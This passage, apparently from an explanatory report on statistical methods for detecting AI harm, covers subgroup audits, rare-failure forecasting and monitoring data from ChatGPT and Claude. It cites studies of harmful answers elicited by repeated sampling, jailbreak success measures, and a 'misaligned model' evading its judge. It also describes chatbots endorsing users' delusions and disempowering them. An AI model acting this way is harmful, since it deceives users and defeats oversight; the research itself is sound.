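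*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials that illustrate the problem. They tested an AI tutor for students preparing for GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16. In physics, chemistry and biology, students with the tutor scored 2 to 3 marks higher on average. The effect on students who qualify for Pupil Premium, extra school funding for disadvantaged children, differed from the effect on other students by 0.57 marks. The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from −2.25 to 3.39 marks, so the true difference could be about as large as the average gain, in either direction.

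For the disadvantaged students, the interval ran from a loss of 0.04 standard deviations to a gain of 0.59. The paper accurately reports "no clear evidence" that the tutor's effect differed between the groups. These results do not establish that both groups gained equally, or even that the disadvantaged students gained.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an AI affects nobody and researchers test 20 independent groups at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant effect. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Otis and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. For their three comparisons, it multiplied the smallest p-value by 3 (earlier performance, from 0.01 to 0.03) and the next by 3/2 (gender, from 0.24 to 0.36), and left the largest unchanged (ChatGPT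 use, 0.52).

Such corrections can favor a developer who wants to defend a no-harm claim. Suppose a test of one group alone would have an 80% chance of detecting that group's loss. If researchers test 100 groups and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, the chance falls to about 25%. A developer could make harm harder to find by testing more groups, then truthfully report that none of them showed a significant loss. Publishing a confidence interval for each group would expose this, because many would be too wide to rule out serious harm.

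Dividing a population into ever finer groups soon leaves too few people in each. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups. An experiment with a million participants would have fewer than one person in each group on average, but estimating an effect requires at least one person with the AI and one without. Even an experiment on everybody alive would have an average of only about 8,000 people in each group, and many groups would be nearly empty because traits tend to occur together.

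### Auditing overlapping groups

Groups can overlap. A 45-year-old nurse who works nights belongs to the groups of nurses, night workers, people over 40 and every combination of these. If a group can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 traits, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. Around 2018, computer scientists began developing algorithms to audit large collections of overlapping groups, mainly to check whether a model's predictions are accurate for every group.

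The simplest version of the algorithm repeatedly finds a group whose predictions are wrong on average by more than a tolerance *α* and shifts them by the average error, until no such group remains. If every group contains at least a share *γ* of the population, each correction reduces the mean squared error by at least *γα*². For outcomes between 0 and 1, that error starts at 1 or less, so the process ends after at most 1/(*γα*²) corrections, however many groups there are. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and groups of at least 1% of the population, the limit is 40,000 corrections. The final predictions are right on average, to within the tolerance, for every group in the collection. With enough data, this guarantee extends to new people from the same population.

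But accurate predictions don't rule out harm. A model can correctly predict that nurses on night shifts will do badly even when the AI is the cause. To check for harm, investigators have to search the results of a randomized experiment for groups that do worse with the AI than without it.

The sample size needed to find groups that lose depends little on how many groups are tested. Suppose a million people take part in an experiment with a success-or-failure outcome, half of them using the AI, and one group contains 1% of the participants. If investigators test only this group, the margin of error for the AI's effect on its success rate is at most 2 percentage points. If they test a million groups and apply the Bonferroni correction, the margin for this group rises to about 5.5 points. Bringing it back to 2 points would take less than eight times as many people.

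The size of each group matters much more. For a group of 100 people, the corrected margin would be about 55 points, so the audit could miss a fall in the success rate from 80% to 30%. If every group of at least 1% did as well with the AI as without it, the audit would support the claim that none of these groups loses more than about 5.5 points on average. It would not rule out much larger losses in smaller groups, in groups defined by unrecorded traits, or among people missing from the data.

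The guarantee also requires checking every group in the collection. When there are billions of groups, finding the worst-affected one can take an impractical amount of computation, so auditors often use shortcuts. A shortcut can miss a group that loses, so finding none does not prove that none exists.

### From "no group loses" to "no person loses"

Even a perfect audit showing that no group loses on average would not show that no person loses. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) come close to making that inference in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They asked 1,174 Argentine adults to solve a business problem in writing, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Access raised the average score by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more, two groups the researchers had defined in advance.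 They write in their abstract that AI "increases performance for all participants".

Their results show large average gains for both groups, but not a gain for every participant. As in Kallus's example with normally distributed outcomes, the share who would do worse depends on the correlation between each person's scores with and without the assistant, which the experiment cannot measure. Under the same assumptions, if the correlation were 0.5, about 20% of the more educated participants and 11% of the less educated ones would do worse with the assistant. At 0.9, the shares would be about 3% and 0.3%.

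Grouping the five people in the income table by occupation as well might have revealed Esther's loss, but the average for any group of two or more can rise while someone in it loses income.

The inference would be valid if the AI had the same effect on everyone in a group. No experiment can confirm that, since two people with the same recorded characteristics may respond differently because of something nobody measured. The inference would also be valid if each group contained only one person, but then the group's average effect would be that person's individual effect, which can't be calculated because only one of the two potential outcomes is observed.

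## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

An experiment can only reveal harm common enough to occur among its participants, however finely it divides them. Developers can test a language model more cheaply before release by sending it thousands of queries and checking the answers, without involving users. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

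If each query has a probability *p* of producing a bad output, independently of the others, the probability of at least one bad output in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. A test of 1,000 queries then has a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, and a test of a million has a 63% chance. A billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures excludes only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

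Near-perfect test scores can hide large differences in reliability for the same reason. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time with one that succeeds 99.999% of the time. The first model fails a hundred times as often, yet has a 37% chance of answering 1,000 test questions without an error.

A count of zero doesn't give the failure rate, and can even leave developers unsure whether their safety training worked. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, asked a model to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The model occasionally wrote an insecure comparison. In 2,000 runs they typically saw no failures, either before or after training meant to make them rarer. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the training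 had helped.

### One query, many answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that an answer to it is bad in some specified way. Averaging this probability over the queries that users send gives the failure rate *p*. A rate of one in a million could mean that one query in a million always produces a bad answer, or that every query produces one once in a million tries. Repeating a query many times helps find failures of the second kind.

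Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this with 313 harmful requests and five small, openly available models. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The researchers recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

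| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is not the rate at which it answers harmfully. A request with an elicitation probability of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same warning about a similar measure, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 tries. The other 26% of requests are not necessarily safe, because 10,000 harmless answers are compatible with an elicitation probability of up to 3 in 10,000.

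Mistakes by the judge could also inflate the figures in the column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never misbehaved would score 63%. But Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9% with the same judge. If the false alarms are spread evenly over the requests, the judge cannot wrongly flag more than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless the judge makes far more mistakes with Llama's answers, most of the 74% reflects real misbehavior.

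The wording of a request also affects the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the riskiest rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who has tested one wording of a request therefore knows little about how the model will respond to another.

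The same risk can be expressed as the number of tries before a failure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to predict a minimum number of answers before an unsafe one appears, which a developer could use to limit repeated attempts. This prediction is difficult because, with ten answers per query, a failure that occurs once in a million tries almost never shows up in the data.

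### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without a single failure is still informative if the researchers know how close each query came to causing one. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast the risk of the worst query that a model will meet after release:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query, and convert it to the score −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
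2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test queries that score at least as high, such as about 1 in 1,000 for the top score among 1,000 queries.
3. Plot the logarithm of this share against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

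On such a line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies log *p* by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is one half, so when *p* is written as a power of ten, the exponent halves at each step.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
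| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 queries in this test would be likely to produce a bad answer if tried once. But among a million queries, the worst one would produce a bad answer about a third of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, the pattern for which the line is straight.

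To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, then compared forecasts from small subsets with the true worst query in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

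Forecasts made by fitting a line to the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

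The total risk can be high even if no single query is especially risky. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ* of eliciting a bad output, the probability of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, this probability is 63%.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check the results. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue that far, but later evidence is less encouraging.

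Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyze why such forecasts go wrong. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecasts too high. If the true relationship is curved, they can be wrong in either direction. If real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacked, they tend to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, counting it as a failure if the model's first word was offensive. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In a case they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

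Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast fits. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60. Training a model to fit its own safety test could spoil the test, so they allow the training to lower risk scores but not raise them. The training still presumably does little for kinds of query that are also missing from the training data.

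Another weakness is that the result depends on so few observations. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index for the toxicity of a model's answers, a number that is larger when extreme scores are more common. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Each estimate from 2,000 prompts used only the 100 highest scores, yet these estimates had passed a standard check of fit.

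### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. Researchers collect answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration.

Suppose a model insults users in 10 of every million answers. It does so in two ways, with a mild insult in 1 answer per million and a crude one in 9. In 1,000 answers, researchers would see no insult 99% of the time. Now suppose that an altered version produces both kinds 10,000 times as often, so 1% of its answers contain the mild insult and 9% the crude one. In 1,000 answers from this version, there will be about 100 insults. Each counts as only 1/10,000 of an insult, because the original model is that much less likely to produce it. The estimate is therefore

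100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000,

which is the correct rate. Direct sampling would need about 11 million answers to be equally precise.

In general, the researchers draw *k* answers *x*₁ to *xₖ* from the altered model. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of an answer under the original model and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, the estimate is

(1/*k*) × the sum of *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*) over the bad answers.

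A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write, so anyone with full access to both versions can calculate these weights exactly.

In practice, the method reduces the number of answers needed by much less than in the example. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to innocent questions, but the team used leading questions for this because ordinary ones would have triggered the behavior too rarely to check.

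Their check is limited because the direct counts came from 10,000 answers per request. With that many answers, an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single harmful answer, and much lower probabilities can't be checked. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and nobody knows how accurate these are.

The estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the altered version gives the mild insult in 10% of its answers but the crude one in only 1 of 100,000. In 99% of samples of 1,000 answers, the crude insult never appears, and the estimate is ten times too low. In the other 1%, it appears, usually once, and its weight is so large that the estimate is about 90 times too high. The method is right on average over many samples, but that doesn't help a developer who takes only one. Taking a few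 more samples would probably not expose the problem, since nearly all of them would give the same wrong estimate.

A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) raises the same problem for a related method. They gradually blend a model with a less safe version, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extrapolate back to the original model. The commenter imagines a blend that makes the insult "numbskull" more likely but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation would miss every use of "buffoon".

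Reichherzer and colleagues found such errors in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and estimated how often it still failed. Each estimate used one batch of about 1,000 labeled answers from an altered version of the model. Their preferred method uses the word probabilities of the failures in that batch to extrapolate the failure rate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

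Reweighting the same answers was often just as accurate, but some of its errors were far larger. In one programming task, none of the insecure programs that the original model wrote appeared in the altered model's output, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Extrapolation came within a third of the direct count there, though on the same task it was five times too high for a version of the model from earlier in training. Checking whether the altered model produces the same failures as the original requires the large direct count that reweighting is supposed to replace.

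Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of even rarer events, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after counting the computation needed to create the altered model. They could verify this because they chose events whose true probability is easy to calculate, such as whether a given word appears in a short text by a small model. When the event required three words in any order, the largest efficiency gain was elevenfold, and a harmful answer can take many more forms than that. Yang and colleagues also warn that stable weights in a sample do not guarantee that it covers forms of the event that nobody has observed.

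All these forms of importance sampling need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which outside auditors often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates made without this access for ten open models and two frontier ones. The failure studied was extreme consumption of computing resources, and the estimates apply to a stated distribution of prompts.

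The best method for estimating rare failures depends on the purpose. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on tiny models with one to four layers, for which an earlier study had established the true rates using about 4 billion random inputs. Importance sampling that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can consist of six successive one-in-ten events. It was closer to the truth overall, but the method that overestimated did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. A heavy penalty seems right for testing a no-harm claim, because an underestimate leads to the release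 of a dangerous model, while an overestimate leads to an unnecessary investigation.

### Where the estimates break

A model's failure rate depends on the mix of queries it receives, and users can change that mix. Suppose a certain kind of query makes up one in a million of all queries and produces a bad answer 1% of the time, causing one bad answer per 100 million queries. If a popular post teaches people to ask that kind of question and its share rises to 1 in 1,000, it causes one bad answer per 100,000 queries, a thousandfold increase with no change to the model. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such shifts, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. They suggest repeating the forecasts with live queries after release.

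Some triggers may be missing from the test. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. Deliberately searching for triggers helps, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. The center, a nonprofit research group, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without finding an input that causes it. Even a perfect estimate would hold only for a stated distribution of inputs, so it would not apply to an attacker who knows the trigger and uses it every time.

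The judge is another source of error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that different evaluation procedures gave sharply different success rates for the same answers. One procedure counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, every request succeeded at least once in 100 tries, but some of the answers were incoherent text that repeated words from the request.

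When failures are rare, even a good judge can raise more false alarms than there are failures. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 100 of every 101 flagged answers are harmless. People can reread the flagged answers and discard the mistakes, but they can't reread the millions that the judge passed, so missed failures are harder to correct. Importance sampling doesn't help, because if the judge can't recognize a kind of failure, it won't count it even when an altered model produces more of it. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behavior that the judge misses.

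### From bad outputs to harmed people

Even an exact failure rate for outputs differs from the rate of harm to people, partly because each person sends many queries. Someone who asks ten questions a day for a year asks 3,650. If one answer in a million is bad, that person has about a 0.36% chance of getting at least one bad answer, so among a million such users about 3,600 would get one.

Perhaps few of the users who get bad answers are harmed. A bad answer harms its reader only if the reader acts on it and ends up worse off than without the AI. In the Kenyan trial, some of the tool's advice was unsafe, but reviewers attributed no hospitalization or death to it. If 1% of bad answers led to harm, about 36 of the million users would be harmed each year. Testing outputs cannot measure that percentage, because it depends on what people do with the answers. The person harmed may also be someone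 other than the user, as when a model helps one person defraud another.

Ordinary outputs can also harm people. An AI adviser left the weaker Kenyan businesses worse off on average, apparently because their owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices. A judge reading such a suggestion would find nothing wrong with it, because the harm depends on the business's finances, which are not in the text. And if Esther lost her customers to competitors who used AI, every answer they received may have been correct and useful, so a test for bad outputs could miss her loss however many queries it covered.

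## Reading monitoring data from deployed systems

Once a system is in use, its developer can observe what happens to real people instead of estimating from tests how often the system will fail. But a published monitoring figure measures harm to those people only indirectly. The harm has to leave a trace in data that somebody collects, and a classifier or a person has to recognize it. An analyst then counts the recognized cases and divides by the number of users, conversations or messages. This process can miss harm at every step, and it can also count cases that aren't harm.

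Some harms don't appear in the data that anyone monitors. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. Her parents knew she was depressed, but neither they nor her human therapist knew she was suicidal. They learned of the conversations months after her death, when a friend asked to see her laptop. Until then, OpenAI presumably had no record of her death to connect with the conversations on its servers. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If so, part of the harm was the conversations she never had with friends, which no classifier can find in a chat log.

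### Distress with and without harm

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
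| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares mean roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one category, so the numbers can't be added up. OpenAI calls the shares initial estimates that may change substantially, and warns that small differences in method can have a large effect when cases are so rare. A follow-up, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), describes new safeguards and tests but gives no new shares. In August 2026 NPR still multiplied the 0.15% share by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week, which assumes that the share stayed the same while the user base grew.

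The figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. They would be the same whether ChatGPT had helped all 1.2 million users who had suicidal plans or harmed them all. The count falls when a person recovers, but also when they stop mentioning their plans, move to another chatbot, or die. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide might lower the count by driving these users away, without helping anybody.

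Comparing the shares with rates in the general population does not show whether the chatbot harms users. Observer, a news site, asked whether chatbots are worsening distress or revealing distress that used to be hard to measure. It cited estimates that 15 to 100 of every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, and that about 5% of American adults have suicidal thoughts. But the psychosis estimate covers new cases, while OpenAI counts any user who shows possible signs in a given week, including people who have been ill for decades. Suicidal planning is rarer than suicidal thoughts, and many people would mention neither to a chatbot. Even if the rates matched, the chatbot could be making some users worse and others better.

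OpenAI also estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. This is closer to a measure of harm because it concerns what the model did, but it is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions. If each of the 1.2 million people got one relevant response a week, the first would leave 42,000 unsatisfactory responses a week and the second 4,200. OpenAI does give absolute scores for a set of difficult test conversations, in which the new model complied with its guidelines 91% of the time and the old one 77%. But it says that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use.

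### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read the messages of 800 million people, so a classifier has to find the cases. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be excellent for such a difficult judgment. Among a million users, it would produce these results.

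| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All users | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

About 61% of the flags are false, because users without signs outnumber those with signs by over 1,400 to one. An analyst who reported the share of users flagged as the share with signs would publish 0.16%, more than twice the true share. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

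If the analyst knows how often the classifier errs, there is a correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Let *p* be the true share of cases and *q* the share flagged. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier caught and non-cases that it flagged by mistake:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

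In the example, this is (0.001629 − 0.001)/0.899, which is 0.07% again.

The correction requires knowing the specificity very precisely. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 0.07% of 800 million users.

| Specificity | Corrected share of users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.078% | 622,000 |
| 99.98% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.022% | 178,000 |
| 99.93% | 0 | 0 |

The corrected estimate is 622,000 people if specificity is 100% and zero if it is 99.93%. An analyst who assumes perfect specificity when it is really 99.93% therefore counts only false alarms, and one who makes the opposite mistake subtracts every real case. At 99.9% the formula gives a negative number, because false alarms alone would exceed the observed 0.07%. Errors in sensitivity do much less damage because they only scale the result. If the classifier catches 45% of cases instead of 90%, the corrected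 share roughly doubles, but an estimate of zero stays at zero.

In its announcement, OpenAI does not give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the 0.07% figure for classifier errors. If it didn't, the specificity must be at least 99.93%. That is possible, especially if people or a second model checked the flags, but outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.07% is false positives.

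Measuring the specificity takes a lot of labeled data. If an evaluator finds no false alarms among 4,300 users known to be non-cases, then by the rule of three the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.07%, but false alarms could still account for the whole published share. Having clinicians read the flagged conversations takes less work, but to find missed cases they would have to read unflagged ones too. If they read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and found no cases, up to 0.03% of unflagged users could still be cases, nearly half the published share.

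Outsiders can test a deployed system by planting cases that it should detect. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is supposed to notify parents of dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. If every account should have triggered an alert, and the system treats them independently, we can be 95% confident that it detects at most about 22% of such cases. OpenAI objects that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were only five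 of those, the limit would be 45%. Common Sense Media also said that alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the system may detect long crises much better than sudden ones.

### People, weeks and messages

Even a perfect count needs a unit. OpenAI's 0.15% refers to users active in a given week, and readers easily take it for the share of users who ever have suicidal plans. If the same people show signs every week, the share over a year is also 0.15%. If different people do each week, then among those who use ChatGPT all year it is

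1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁵² = 7.5%.

If the same 800 million people use the system throughout, the number who experience a crisis could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 60 million. The true number must fall between these extremes, since some crises last for months and others for days, but a weekly share isn't enough to determine it. The two extremes also call for different responses. A small group in constant crisis might be reachable with individual help, whereas a brief crisis in one user out of 13 would be a risk of ordinary use.

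Figures on heavy use have the same ambiguity. The Korea Times reports that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average gives little information about a teenager who spends every evening on it. If the 2% is a daily share and the teenagers in it change from day to day, as many as 45% of teenagers could have such a session within a month.

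The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per message or per user. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users, because most messages from a person in crisis may be about something else and people who write a lot add more to the total number of messages. A user who sends 1,000 messages about homework lowers the rate per message without making anyone safer.

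The denominator can also change over time. If the number of people with suicidal plans stayed at 1.2 million while ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to 900 million, the share would fall from 0.15% to 0.13%, which could be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that its user base is becoming more global and diverse, and that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. More frequent use gives the classifier more chances to flag a person in a given week, which would raise the share. People who quit because the system harmed them drop out of both the count and the denominator.

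### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

A study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes closer to measuring harm than OpenAI's figures do, because it examines what the AI did to users as well as the state they were in. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. This potential is severe when, for example, an AI confirms a user's delusion of being under surveillance.

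A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as most coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated these from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

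In some conversations, users' own messages gave evidence that the potential harm had occurred. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues estimated that the cases involving beliefs made up 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and those involving actions 0.018%. They think these rates are probably too low, because people can act on bad advice without returning to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

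The confidence interval covers only chance in the choice of conversations, and the classifier's mistakes could matter far more. Opus looked for real effects only in conversations where it had already rated the potential as moderate or severe, about 7,200 for beliefs. A rate of 0.048% corresponds to about 720 of these, so a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce the same figure even if no user had acted on a false belief. The researchers checked this part of the classifier on a handful of examples, because real cases are so rare. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones when they searched for examples. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate is 2% or 8%.

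They tested the ratings of potential more thoroughly, though still on only 50 conversations. One person rated each conversation on seven scales, and Opus matched that person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but it does not establish how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation severe. Even if it made no such errors in the 50 conversations, its error rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, the 110,233 conversations would produce more than 6,000 false alarms, compared with the roughly 1,140 conversations that Opus rated severe for beliefs.

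Some false positives are easy to recognize. Among 539 conversations flagged because users seemed to treat the AI as an authority, the second most common kind was the reverse, in which users made the AI address them as "Master". In a separate sample, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

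The researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so the rate of 1 in 1,300 also doesn't show how the risk is spread across people. If every conversation carries the same risk, a person who has 500 conversations a year has a 32% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort beliefs. If all the severe conversations belong to 1% of users, who talk to Claude as often as everyone else, then 99% of people face no risk and the other 1% face it in one conversation out of 13. Rates do differ widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate can therefore understate the risk to someone who asks Claude about a marriage, because so many of the conversations it covers are about software.

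User ratings would be a poor way to detect harm. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only where users had come to regret an action or a judgment.

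In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one possible explanation they give is a change in the denominator. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the share of disempowering conversations doubles from 1% to 2%, although there are still only 10 of them.

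### Reports without a denominator

Developers can only search the data they have, so others collect reports from people who believe an AI harmed them or a relative. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that has gathered almost 450 accounts from 31 countries of delusions linked to chatbots. Most concern ChatGPT, and men are overrepresented.

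Neither pattern shows who is most at risk. ChatGPT may dominate the reports because it has the most users, and men may be more likely to develop such delusions or to have relatives who report them. The total is just as hard to interpret. There would be about 4,500 victims if one in ten contacted the project, but 4.5 million if one in 10,000 did. Victims who still believe the delusion will not report it, and news coverage can multiply the reports even if the amount of harm stays the same.

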